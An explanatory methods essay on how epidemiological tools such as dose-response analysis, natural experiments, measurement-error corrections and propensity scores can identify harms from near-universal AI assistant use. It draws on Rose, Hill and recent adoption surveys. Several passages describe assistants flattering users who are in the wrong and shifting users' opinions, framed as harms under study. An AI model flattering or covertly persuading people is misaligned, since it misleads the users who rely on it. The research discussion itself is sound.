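# Dose-Response and Natural Experiments for Identifying Harms from Near-Universal AI Use

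## Why universal exposure hides a cause

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are programs that answer people in ordinary language. People ask them for facts, drafts, medical advice and comfort, and researchers have begun to ask whether using them is harmful. The suspected harms include flattery of people who are in the wrong, shifts in opinion, and reliance that is hard to give up. Researchers ordinarily test for such harms by comparing users with non-users. That comparison gets harder as use spreads, because non-users become scarce and those who remain are unusual.

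Two families of methods use the differences in exposure that remain. Dose-response analysis compares people who use an assistant a lot with people who use it a little. Natural experiments rely on events that change people's use for reasons unrelated to the people themselves, such as an outage, an age limit or a product update. Both can support some causal claims but not others, and epidemiologists worked out much of the reason decades ago in debates about tap water and cigarettes.

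### Rose's argument

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a cause, studies within that population will miss the cause and find only markers of susceptibility. He asked readers to imagine a country where everyone smokes twenty cigarettes a day. Researchers who compare people who get lung cancer with those who don't find no difference in smoking. They do find genetic differences, so they conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease. They are right in one sense, because when everyone smokes the same amount, susceptibility determines who gets sick.

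He also gave a real example. Within Scotland, local death rates from heart disease showed no visible relation to the softness of the water, because all Scottish water is soft. Across the United Kingdom, where the water varies, death rates were higher where the water was softer, and the correlation was strong (0.67 in magnitude). A study confined to Scotland could have run for decades without detecting this relationship.

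Rose used cases like these to distinguish the causes of cases from the causes of incidence, that is, why this person fell ill from why the population has so much of the illness. Pearce (2010), in *Epidemiology in a Changing World*, accepts the statistics but objects to the wording. In a country where everyone smokes, smoking causes the individual tumours just as surely as it causes the national rate, but it doesn't explain the *variation* in who gets cancer. As smoking becomes more common, it explains less of that variation while accounting for more of the cases. Pearce illustrates this with a lung cancer risk of 20% in smokers and 2% in non-smokers. When half the population smokes, smoking explains about 8% of the variation and accounts for 82% of the cases. When 90% smoke, it explains 2% of the variation and accounts for 89% of the cases. If the calculation is extended to a population where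 everyone smokes, smoking explains none of the variation and accounts for 90% of the cases.

A finding about who is susceptible therefore never rules out the exposure as a cause. Pearce uses the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disease that damages people only if they carry a certain gene *and* eat a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine. Nearly everyone eats such a diet, so the disease looks purely genetic, yet the treatment is to change what the child eats. Something similar could easily happen with chatbots. *AI Chatbots* (2026), from Virginia's legislative commission on technology (JCOTS), lists "delusional spirals" among the harms that some users have suffered. Suppose researchers compare users who spiralled with users who did not, and find that the first group had more mental illness beforehand. They would have learned who is vulnerable, but not whether the chatbot was also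 a necessary part of the cause, because both groups used one.

### What a causal claim compares

The vocabulary of potential outcomes helps describe what such a study misses. A person's score on a depression questionnaire next June might differ depending on whether they spend the year before it using no assistant, using one for ten minutes a day, or using one for two hours a day. Statisticians call the three possible scores potential outcomes and write them Y(0), Y(10) and Y(120). The causal effect of two hours a day compared with none is Y(120) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both scores, because the person lives through only one version of the year.

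Researchers therefore rely on averages over many people. The dose-response curve plots the population average of Y(d) against the dose d, showing how the population would fare on average if everyone had that dose. Researchers can directly observe only how people fare at the doses they chose for themselves. The observed association between amount of use and outcome, called the usage gradient, matches the slope of the dose-response curve only if light and heavy users would have done equally well at equal doses.

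*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) outlines a study of chatbot use and depression in adolescents aged 13 to 17. One difficulty it lists is that teenagers prone to depression may seek support from a chatbot. Heavy users would then have more depression even if the chatbot had no effect or helped a little. This is confounding, in which a shared cause of dose and outcome makes their association differ from the causal effect.

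An estimand is the exact causal quantity that a study sets out to estimate. It specifies a population, two doses, an outcome and a span of time. One example is the average difference in depression score after twelve months between thirty minutes of chatbot use a day and none, among 13- to 17-year-olds with no earlier diagnosis. "Does AI make people dependent?" is too vague to be an estimand. Most of the confusion about harms from widely used technology comes from people who estimate one quantity and report it as another.

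### Three questions that sound alike

To separate the effect of a person's own AI use from the effect of everyone else's, we can write Y(d, a) for the person's outcome when their own dose is d and everyone else uses AI to extent a.

The effect of a little more use is Y(d + 10, a) − Y(d, a), for people at their current doses. A company considering a daily usage cap needs this number, as does anyone considering cutting down.

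The effect of a person's own AI use, compared with no use, is Y(d, a) − Y(0, a). The person's dose falls to zero while everyone else's use stays the same. This is the relevant comparison for a parent deciding whether to allow a child an assistant, because the child's classmates will still have one.

The effect of mass adoption on a society is Y(d, a) − Y(0, 0), the difference between the world as it is and a world where assistants never spread. This includes the effects of other people's use and of what Parikh and colleagues call ambient exposure, the AI influence that reaches people through institutions and media whether or not they use AI. We have no unexposed copy of the society to compare it with.

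Using AI a little more, using it at all, and living where everyone uses it can have different effects, even opposite ones. An assistant might help each student who uses it get ahead of classmates who don't, while widespread use leaves the whole class knowing less. People often confuse these effects. For example, they may conclude that AI use is harmless because heavy users are no worse off than light users, although that comparison doesn't show how either group would fare with no use. Short laboratory experiments can lead to a similar mistake, because they expose people to AI for a single task and measure the result soon afterwards. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying diet through one meal in a laboratory, which can teach a good deal about digestion but very little about the effects of decades of eating.

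### A harm with no gradient

Suppose that any regular use of an assistant raises the yearly risk of some harm from 2% to 12%, and that further use adds no risk. This pattern is plausible. For example, if the harm comes from no longer attempting a first draft alone, the full effect might occur in the first month of light use. In the hypothetical population below, all 10,000 people use an assistant, and there is no confounding.

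| Daily use | People | Cases in a year | Observed risk | Risk for the same people at zero dose | Cases due to their own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Under 15 minutes | 3,000 | 360 | 12% | 2% | 300 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 4,000 | 480 | 12% | 2% | 400 |
| Over 60 minutes | 3,000 | 360 | 12% | 2% | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% | 2% | 1,000 |

Light, moderate and heavy users all have a risk of 12%, so the usage gradient is zero, even though the assistant causes five in six cases. No one can observe the fifth column, which gives the risk without the assistant. If every 2% in that column were 12%, the assistant would be harmless, but the first four columns would be the same. The records are therefore consistent with either a thousand avoidable cases or none.

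A larger sample would not help, because the data include no one near zero use and the slope is flat within the range they cover. A randomised trial that only varied use between ten and ninety minutes would not help either, since it would correctly find that extra minutes within that range do no harm. Company records inherently have this gap. Parikh and colleagues point out that chat logs and app statistics cover only active users, and compare using them to studying smoking with data only on cigarette buyers.

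The three questions have different answers here. A little more use adds no risk, while any use compared with none adds 10 percentage points. If other people's use has also raised a non-user's risk from 1% to 2%, mass adoption has added 11 percentage points to a user's risk.

Parikh and colleagues allow that AI may do good at moderate doses and harm at extreme ones, and a straight line fitted to that U-shaped curve can also be flat. This problem is milder than a step at zero, because a researcher who plots the groups separately will see the bend. With a step at zero, any use causes the full harm, so plotting users by dose shows no difference.

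Detecting the step in risk between non-users and users depends less on how many non-users remain than on who they are. Pearce argues that a near-universal cause can still be studied as long as some variation in exposure remains, and he is right about the arithmetic. If the table included 500 non-users who resembled everyone else, about 10 would suffer the harm, compared with 60 at the users' risk, and the difference would be easy to detect. But if there were 300 non-users who were older and sicker than everyone else, they might have a risk of 9% for reasons unrelated to AI. The gap between users and non-users would then be 3 points, although the true effect is 10, and sampling error alone would be a little over 3 points either way. If those 300 people had a risk of 15%, the assistant would appear to be protective.

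### How near to universal exposure is

If exposure means choosing to use an assistant, no country had reached universal exposure by late 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter. The share rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, with the United Arab Emirates at 73.3%, Singapore at 64.3% and Thailand at 13.4%, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). *微软报告* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports 40.6% for South Korea and 33.0% for the United States from the same Microsoft series.

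American surveys give higher figures than Microsoft's estimate, but they vary. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults had ever used chatbots as of February. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), a poll published in April, found that 50% had used an AI service in the past week. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) reports that by May 65% had used a large language model in the past week. Parikh and colleagues cite a figure from Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, based on fieldwork in June 2025, that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The Brookings figure is older than those from Pew and Ipsos but higher than both, which suggests that the wording of the question, and probably the choice of panel, matters about as much as the date. Web search was the most common personal purpose in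 the Brookings survey, and some people who search with AI may not think of themselves as chatbot users. In Britain, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites a survey in which 58% had used a language model and 35% did so at least weekly.

Age divides people more sharply than any of these disagreements. The shares below are Pew Research Center's, for US adults in February 2026.

| Age | Ever use chatbots | Use them daily | Use them for emotional support or advice | Read AI summaries in search results |
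|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 20% | 72% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 13% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 4% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 2% | 38% |

In a 2025 survey cited by JCOTS, 64% of American teenagers used chatbots. Use also varies with income. *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (USAFacts, 2026) summarises Census Bureau data from June 2025, in which someone had recently used AI in 76.7% of households earning $150,000 or more, against 40.2% of those earning under $25,000. Because these groups overlap, the share of users is presumably higher among young, well-paid graduates than in any single row of a published table. Non-users are already few in that group, though they are still the majority among retired people.

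Strictly speaking, exposure to AI is nearly universal only if exposure is defined broadly. Brookings cites a late-2024 study in which about 99% of Americans used at least one product with AI features in a week, including navigation apps, but only 36% realised that those products used AI. By December 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) had reported that 77% of US adults saw such summaries at least sometimes. Many people whom surveys classify as not using chatbots are therefore poor substitutes for people with no exposure to AI.

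AI use is also changing fast. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Ipsos polling cited in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that the share of respondents who never use AI tools fell from 26% to 17% between November 2025 and April 2026. Rose thought the clues to a universal cause had to come from differences between populations or changes over time, and AI use currently shows plenty of both. Pearce says such comparisons prove little by themselves, because whole countries and whole years differ in too many ways, but he values them for suggesting what to study next.

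Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* reports the reasons non-users gave Pew for not using chatbots: 83% were not interested, 79% worried about their personal information, 76% did not trust chatbots to be accurate and 55% did not know how to use them. These reasons make it hard to use non-users as a comparison group in a study of harm. People who distrust what chatbots tell them would probably also be hard for chatbots to persuade. People who don't know how to use them may differ from users in age, schooling and health, all of which affect how well they perform a task alone. Adjusting for age and education would remove some of these differences, but probably not the difference in distrust, which few datasets record.

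### The three harms as outcomes

JCOTS lists sycophancy and emotional dependence among its concerns but acknowledges that there is little evidence that chatbot design causes emotional harm across whole populations. Better evidence requires outcomes that two research teams would count the same way.

**Sycophancy** is an assistant's tendency to affirm a user's views or actions when that is not warranted. One way to measure it is to collect people's own accounts of quarrels, have independent raters decide who was at fault, and count how often the assistant sides with the writer when the raters blamed the writer. This rate is the outcome in a study of what makes assistants sycophantic, such as whether they become more so after months with the same user, but it is the dose in a study of how sycophancy affects people, so a paper has to state which it means.

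A **persuasion effect** is a change in beliefs or attitudes caused by conversation with an assistant. Researchers can measure it by asking people how far they agree with a policy statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation about it, then subtracting the change in people randomly assigned to discuss something else. Experiments have shown that such effects exist. Parikh and colleagues cite work in which AI-written policy arguments moved attitudes as much as human-written ones, and other work in which writing with a biased model shifted the writers' own views. Self-reports are a poor substitute for the before-and-after measure. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated, but someone whom an assistant has persuaded smoothly may not feel manipulated.

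Wide use of assistants does not mean wide exposure to political persuasion, either. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of US adults did so, which leaves many unexposed people for comparison. Rose's problem would return if assistants leaned the same way on everyday subjects that everyone asks about. Every user's opinion might then shift two points in the same direction. Because users would stay in the same order on the scale, a survey taken afterwards would not reveal the shift.

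**Dependence** is reliance on an assistant that persists or grows even though its benefit does not, with distress or impairment when the assistant is gone. A translator who uses an assistant all day and benefits every time relies on it heavily but is not dependent in this sense. Rainie and Anderson report that 39% of users say they are growing overly dependent on language models for answers, but this worry may or may not match what would happen if the service closed. Researchers can measure impairment by comparing a person's score on a task done without the assistant with the same person's score before adopting it. This works for an accountant who adopted an assistant at forty, but a child who has had one since learning to write has no earlier score. As those children grow up, researchers will lose these earlier scores as well as the non-users they could have compared users with.

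## What counts as a dose of an AI assistant

The table in the previous section sorts people into light, moderate and heavy users by minutes a day, mainly because minutes are easy to picture. Nothing about sycophancy, persuasion or dependence makes minutes the right unit. Researchers can measure a person's exposure to an assistant in at least six ways, which rank people differently.

### Six measures, two users

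Ana and Ben are two invented users of an AI assistant. Ana is a lawyer who pastes in long contracts and reads the replies. Ben is a student who sends short messages all day about his flatmates, his girlfriend and what to have for lunch.

| Measure | Ana | Ben | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 90 | 25 | Ana |
| Messages a day | 6 | 40 | Ben |
| Months since adoption | 30 | 5 | Ana |
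| Share of everyday decisions handed over | 5% | 50% | Ben |
| Main purpose | Contracts | Personal advice | Depends on the harm |
| How often the assistant sides with them when they are wrong | 10% | 50% | Ben |

Minutes of use measure dose well for harms that work by displacement, where time with a chatbot replaces time with friends or time practicing a skill. But they also include time a user spends reading something else with the chat window open. Message counts better approximate how many times an assistant could flatter or persuade someone, though a one-word reply counts as much as a page.

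The number of months since adoption matters for slow harms such as loss of skill, and it may also change the effect of a given daily dose. But on any one date, the people who have used an assistant longest are the early adopters, who differ from late adopters in many other ways.

The share of decisions delegated is probably the closest of the six to what people fear about dependence. It is also the hardest to measure, because it requires a count of all the decisions a person makes, and Ben's chat history leaves out the ones he made alone.

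A dose of AI use can be divided by purpose. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) first asked users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, to pick their main reason for using it. Many had several reasons, so the second wave of the study asked people to rate each purpose separately. Ratings like these let a study treat companionship and productivity as two doses.

The strength of a behaviour such as affirmation is a property of the model, and experimenters can set it directly, for instance by steering the model's internal activity. A user's dose is that strength multiplied by the number of occasions for the behaviour. Suppose Ana raises two matters a week in which she is in the wrong, and Ben raises twenty. At the rates in the table, Ana gets one unwarranted affirmation every five weeks and Ben gets ten a week. Ben's dose of sycophancy is therefore fifty times Ana's,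 even though she spends 3.6 times as many minutes with the assistant. If many users resembled these two and sycophancy harmed them, a study that ranked people by minutes could find that heavy users were better off.

The choice of measure matters in real data too. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, correlated 400 students' dependence scores with several measures of use. The correlation was 0.48 for the variety of uses, 0.37 for frequency and only 0.12 for duration. A researcher who tried all of these could report whichever suited their argument, so researchers should name the dose in advance and explain how it is supposed to cause the harm.

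### When the same dose is a different treatment

All six measures describe use that people choose. Parikh and colleagues place such use in a wider scheme borrowed from air pollution research, which distinguishes ambient pollution, the concentration in a city's air, from personal exposure, what one resident breathes in. For AI, the ambient exposure described earlier includes the algorithms that rank search results, score credit applications or sort patients in an emergency department. Personal exposure is direct, voluntary use. The analogy doesn't hold for geography, because a factory pollutes its own neighbourhood while one model update can reach millions of people wherever they live. Parikh and colleagues also concede that the line between ambient and personal exposure is unclear, since someone scrolling through health posts that an algorithm selected is both making a choice and receiving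 an ambient exposure.

One framework divides personal exposure into five dimensions: access, the portfolio of tools, intensity, purpose and dependency. Minutes, messages and months of use all fall under intensity. Its accompanying survey of 1,163 US adults gives a reason to record purpose as well. About 17% of all respondents used AI for health, but 30% of Black respondents did (from a small subsample), and general adoption did not predict this. Dependency can be part of the exposure in a study of depression, for example, but in a study of dependence it is the outcome.

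Three more dimensions are institutional: the regulatory environment, the platform's governance (such as its safety filters and data retention), and the model's properties, including how often the company updates it. Users don't control these, but all three determine what an hour of use contains, so two tools with identical screens can be quite different exposures.

The notation Y(60), a person's outcome at sixty minutes of use a day, presupposes that sixty minutes is always the same treatment. Statisticians include this requirement in the "stable unit treatment value assumption". Parikh and colleagues argue that AI violates it, because the company changes the model between measurements and the model adapts to each user.

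Suppose sixty minutes a day with a company's spring model raises the risk of some harm by 4 percentage points, and after a July update the same sixty minutes has no effect on that risk. A study with half its follow-up on each side of the update would find an effect of about 2 points, which is wrong for both models. Recording dates and model versions would let researchers estimate the two effects separately. It would also help them avoid confusing dose with version if paying subscribers use the assistant more and get new models first. Heavy and light users would then be using different models, and the dose-response slope would mix the effect of dose with the effect of version.

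Personalisation is harder to handle, because no release date separates one version from the next. If Ben has complained to his assistant about his flatmates for five months, it may have adapted to take his side. That adaptation results from his earlier use, so adjusting for it would remove some of the effect under study. Without the adjustment, the estimate is an average over people with different histories of use. An accurately stated estimand is therefore rather narrow, something like the effect of using this assistant for thirty minutes a day, with memory switched on, as the company ran it in 2026.

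### Where the numbers come from

Self-reports are easy to collect, and they are the only source that can cover every assistant on every device. But the questions are often coarse. The baseline survey for *Safety Nudges* (2026) asked people to look over their chat history and estimate how many messages they sent per day. This is a good idea because it relies less on memory and is closer to counting. But the top answer was "more than 20", so Ben, who sends 40 messages a day, would be grouped with someone who sends 200. People may also shade their answers. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) warns that respondents may underreport AI use because they find it embarrassing. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which linked survey answers to platform records, makes the related point that answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what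 they do.

Platform logs record exact times and the full text, but they follow accounts, and an account is not always one person. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), researchers studied users of Microsoft's Copilot, whom they could identify by logins and cookies. They then repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could identify users only by scrambled internet addresses. They removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations to exclude shared networks, but still call this method far less reliable. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone who were given a chatbot, 40% of respondents said they lent their phones to other teachers who wanted to use it. The borrowers' use would appear under the lenders' names. Teachers in that study also reported more AI use than the logs contained, and bad memory may not explain the whole gap, since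 a teacher could correctly report using the chatbot on a borrowed phone.

Unlike platform logs, browser tracking includes people who don't use AI and the months before the others started. The household study used browsing records from 2021 to 2024 that the market-research firm Comscore collected from a panel of US households, so researchers could see what a household did online before ChatGPT existed and which sites it visited just before and after a chat. However, household records don't isolate one person's use either, and they cover only particular machines. Pew Research Center (2025) lists similar gaps in its own browsing study, which missed apps and probably many work devices.

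Donated chat histories give researchers detailed logs from people who can also answer questions. European data-protection law entitles people to a copy of their data, and 300 users requested theirs and donated them for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), the histories of 36 American undergraduates show an average of 45 sessions each over about a year, with a standard deviation of 66, so a few students must account for much of the total. At 13.2 minutes a session, the average student's recorded use comes to only about ten hours.

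It is unclear whether donors resemble everyone else. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that Character.AI users were more likely to donate if they were single, disclosed more about themselves or had used the service longer, and less likely if their well-being was high. The paper is inconsistent about intensity of use, since the text describes donors as more intensive users but the note to the regression table reports the opposite. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) is more reassuring. It found that 425 people who uploaded a further set of records used ChatGPT about as often as 342 who did not. But all 767 were established ChatGPT users whom the researchers had already selected, so the comparison leaves out anyone who would never have joined the study.

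Only a few studies check reported AI use against records. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes one in which the general public's estimates of their own use correlated moderately with their browsing data. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025) compared 24 survey answers with 24 donated histories. The two sources roughly agreed on minutes per session and activity on a typical day, but not on style of use. Paragraph-length prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers than in the logs, which were full of one-line prompts. Dose-response studies depend on how accurately each person reports their use, but this comparison can't measure that because Voncken deliberately did not link the answers to the histories. The two groups' averages could match even if everyone in them were wrong about their own use.

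### How random error shrinks a slope

Let D be a person's true usual dose and Y the outcome, and suppose the two lie on a straight line with some scatter:

Y = α + βD + ε

Here β is the true slope and ε stands for everything else that affects Y. Assume that ε is unrelated to D, so there is no confounding. The researcher doesn't have D, only a noisy measurement W = D + U, where U is random error that averages zero and is unrelated to both D and ε. The usual fitted slope of Y on W is their covariance divided by the variance of W:

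Cov(Y, W) / Var(W) = β × Var(D) / [Var(D) + Var(U)]

The error is unrelated to Y, so it adds nothing to the covariance, but it spreads out the measured doses, which makes the denominator larger. The estimated slope is therefore the true slope, β, times a fraction called the reliability, which is the share of the variation in measured dose that reflects real differences between people.

In a one-day diary, some of the people with the highest totals are heavy users, and others are moderate users having a heavy day. The second group's outcomes match their moderate habits, so the average outcome for everyone with a high total is closer to the middle than the average for heavy users alone.

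In *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*, a diary study of 71 students, roughly half of the variance in AI use came from fluctuation within the same person. One day's entry would therefore have a reliability of about 0.5 as a measure of a student's usual use. Suppose that each extra hour of usual daily use raises a depression score by 3 points. A study with one diary day per student would estimate 1.5 points, and recruiting ten thousand students would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 3. Averaging over k days divides the variance of the fluctuation by k, which makes the reliability k/(k + 1) here, so a week of diaries gives a reliability of 0.875 and an estimate of 2.6 points. This assumes that the days fluctuate independently, which would not hold in exam weeks.

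Under the same assumptions, the reliability equals the square of the correlation between the measured dose and the true one, so a moderate correlation means low reliability. If self-reports correlate at 0.4 with true use, their reliability is 0.16, and the 3-point effect shrinks to about half a point. *Relationship Between Generative AI Use and Life Satisfaction* measured Hong Kong adults' daily use with a self-report question on a four-point scale. To support the question, it cites a meta-analysis that found moderate correlations between reported and logged media use. Correlations of that size are weak support for using the question to estimate a slope.

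A researcher who knows the reliability can divide the estimated slope by it to recover the true slope, but this also multiplies the margin of error, here by about six. The reliability is also hard to know. Browsing records miss phone apps, so part of the disagreement between surveys and browsing records comes from gaps in the records, and squaring the correlation between the two would understate the surveys' reliability.

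### When error does something else

The formula holds only if the error is random, and often it isn't. Suppose that everyone uses an assistant for forty minutes a day and that it has no effect on anyone. Unhappy people, who tend to think badly of their own habits, report sixty minutes, and everyone else reports forty. The survey will show that people who report more use are unhappier, although everyone's actual use is the same. This kind of error is a particular risk when one questionnaire collects both the dose and the outcome.

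Consistent underreporting makes effects look bigger. If people report exactly half of their true minutes, the slope per reported hour is twice the true one, so the 3-point effect appears as 6 points. Measurement error in a confounder can also inflate the slope. If a researcher adjusts for loneliness with a poor measure, the estimated effect of the chatbot still includes some of the effect of loneliness.

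Some random error in measuring dose makes the estimated slope less precise but doesn't bias it. Suppose a researcher assigns every pupil the average use of their school. Pupils' true doses vary around that average, but as long as this variation is unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome, the slope of a straight-line fit is still correct on average.

Errors in measuring use distort curves with a step differently. In the previous section's hypothetical population, non-users had a 2% risk and users 12%. Suppose 500 people say they never use an assistant, but 100 of them do. The group's risk is then 4%, and the apparent effect of use falls from 10 points to 8. If errors are most common near the boundary, where light users and non-users are often mistaken for each other, the lightest users also look safer than they are. A sudden step then looks like a gradual rise, so a smooth curve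 drawn from noisy doses is poor evidence that harm builds up gradually.

### Dependence scales that contain the dose

In studies of dependence, the outcome is sometimes partly a measure of use. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026) used four questions to spare participants an 18-item dependence scale. Two cover how often people use language models and for how long per session, and two cover whether they think they overuse them or depend on them. Suppose the four answers had the same spread and were added up. If the answers within each pair agreed perfectly but the two pairs were uncorrelated, the total would still correlate at 0.71 with use.

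Longer scales have a milder version of the problem. The LLM-D12, whose English items appear in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026), includes "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making", which a frequent user could endorse without being harmed. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), people who used language models several times a day scored higher on instrumental dependency, the subscale that covers reliance for decisions, than people who used them less than daily. The two groups did not differ on relationship dependency.

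Wu and colleagues warn that existing measures often conflate frequent use with loss of control. Yet their scale includes the item "I delegate almost all my academic tasks to AI", which measures dose, and they count the scale's correlation with use as evidence that the scale works. Frequency of use correlated at 0.30 with functional dependence, the subscale containing that item, but at only 0.16 with loss of control. That pattern would appear if the items measuring use and dependence overlap, or if heavy use makes students unable to work alone, and these correlations cannot distinguish the two explanations.

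Reviewers have found the same weakness across the field. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) examined 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found that the questions often did not match the researchers' own definition of dependence. They note that someone who agrees with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" may simply find it useful. One of the studies took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, found at least seven instruments, each supported by only a few studies.

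Asking people directly whether they are dependent doesn't avoid the circularity. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Self-reported dependence correlated at 0.53 with frequency of use, 0.21 with time since first use and 0.17 with session length. The typical person in the dependent group used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest. Milton and colleagues note that some US states require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours, and suggest that policymakers might consider frequency instead. They don't think their findings justify immediate reform.

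The same paper gives another reason for that caution. When participants described what dependence meant to them, one of the three factors they named was chronic use, or frequent, habitual use across many situations. Someone who holds that view and opens a chatbot ten times a day will naturally agree that they are dependent. The 0.53 therefore partly reflects what young adults mean by the word, and the low figure for long sessions may only mean that they don't consider long sessions part of dependence. How much of the 0.53 would remain without this overlap is unknown.

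The existing scales failed in the opposite direction. The 74 participants who called themselves dependent disagreed with the scales' items on average. On whether losing access would be unbearable, their median answer was the lowest possible, the same as everyone else's. Many of the items come from addiction research and seem to miss what the participants described in their own words, such as a programmer's feeling that their coding skills had begun to waste away.

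Before using a scale, a researcher can at least separate the items that describe use from those that describe what happens without the assistant. The statement "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" is of the second kind, and in the survey by Milton and colleagues it correlated at 0.46 with self-reported dependence. If the usage gradient disappears when the items about use are removed, it probably appeared only because the scale had counted use twice. A test of unaided performance is better still, because its score includes no report of use.

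## Estimating a dose-response curve from observed use

Most studies of AI use and harm record how much people use an assistant and how they are doing, then look for a slope between the two. Finding out whether heavier users are worse off is fairly easy, but working out how much of the slope the assistant caused is much harder.

### Hill's gradient

In a 1965 lecture, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out nine things to consider before calling an association between an exposure and a disease causal. One, which he called the biological gradient, was whether more exposure goes with more disease. His example was that lung cancer deaths rise steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked per day. Hill thought this added a great deal to the simpler fact that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers.

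A gradient counts as evidence because it rules out some other explanations. If drinking caused lung cancer, for example, smokers could have higher rates than non-smokers simply because they drink more. But drinking could explain the gradient only if it also kept rising from five cigarettes a day to ten to twenty, and many possible confounders don't rise with the dose in this way.

Some confounders can produce a dose-response gradient. For example, the risk that a baby has Down's syndrome rises with birth order, but this is because the risk rises with the mother's age, and women having a fifth child are usually older than women having a first.

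Loneliness could do the same with chatbots, if very lonely people chat more than mildly lonely ones. The outcome can also affect the dose (reverse causation). Someone whose depression deepens in March may start talking to a chatbot at night, and a survey in April will find both heavy use and a high depression score. Reverse causation was less of a concern for Hill, because early lung cancer does not make people start smoking twenty years before they are diagnosed.

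### From the observed slope to the curve

The dose-response curve is E[Y(d)], the average outcome across the population if everyone had dose d. A survey gives E[Y | D = d], the average outcome among people whose actual dose is d. A researcher needs two assumptions to estimate the first from the second, in addition to the earlier requirement that a minute of use be the same treatment for everyone.

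One assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding at any dose. This means that people who now use an assistant for sixty minutes a day would, on average, do as well at ten minutes as those already at ten, provided the two groups match on everything the researcher recorded about them before the period of use, such as age, income and earlier depression. The same must hold for every other dose on the curve.

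The other assumption, which statisticians call positivity, is that every kind of person appears at every dose. If every unemployed 19-year-old in the data uses an assistant for over an hour a day, the data contain no information about how unemployed 19-year-olds fare at ten minutes a day.

When both assumptions hold, the curve is

E[Y(d)] = average over X of E[Y | D = d, X]

The researcher finds the average outcome for each kind of person at dose d, then averages these results, weighting each kind by its share of the whole population.

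### The generalised propensity score

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant for 10, 30 or 60 minutes a day, and half of them are lonely. Lonely people score 6 points higher on a depression questionnaire. Compared with 10 minutes of use, 30 minutes adds nothing to anyone's score and 60 minutes adds 1 point.

| Daily use | Lonely people (average score) | Other people (average score) | Observed average | Reweighted average |
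|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 (10) | 250 (4) | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 30 minutes | 150 (10) | 150 (4) | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 60 minutes | 250 (11) | 100 (5) | 9.3 | 8.0 |

The observed averages rise by 3.6 points from the lightest users to the heaviest. The true effect accounts for 1 point of that rise, and confounding by loneliness accounts for the other 2.6 points.

Weighting by a propensity score can remove the confounding from loneliness. The score is the probability that a person with given characteristics has the dose they actually have. Of the 500 lonely people, 100 use the assistant for ten minutes, so their score is 0.2. Of the 500 people who aren't lonely, 250 do, so their score is 0.5. The researcher weights each person by one divided by their score, so the 100 lonely people count as five each and the 250 others as two each, for a total of 500 in each group. The reweighted sample is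 half lonely, like the population, and its average outcome is 7.0. The same procedure at sixty minutes gives 8.0, which recovers the true difference of 1 point.

A researcher matching people on one yes-or-no characteristic, such as loneliness, could compare lonely people with each other. Almost nobody has an exact match on forty characteristics, so the score helps by reducing them to one number.

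Minutes of use are continuous, so the probability that someone uses an assistant for exactly 37.4 minutes is zero. The generalised propensity score therefore replaces the probability with a probability density. The version that the economists Keisuke Hirano and Guido Imbens published in 2004 has the following steps.

1. Model the dose. The researcher regresses the logarithm of daily minutes on X. This gives each person a predicted dose, with a bell curve of likely doses around it.
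2. Calculate each person's score, R, which is the height of their bell curve at the dose they actually had. Take someone with a predicted dose of 30 minutes and a spread of 0.8 on the log scale. If they use the assistant for 30 minutes, their score is 0.50, and if they use it for 60 minutes it is 0.34.
3. Check the balance. Once the researcher has grouped people by their score for a particular dose, age, income and the rest should no longer predict who has that dose. If they still do, the model in step 1 needs work.
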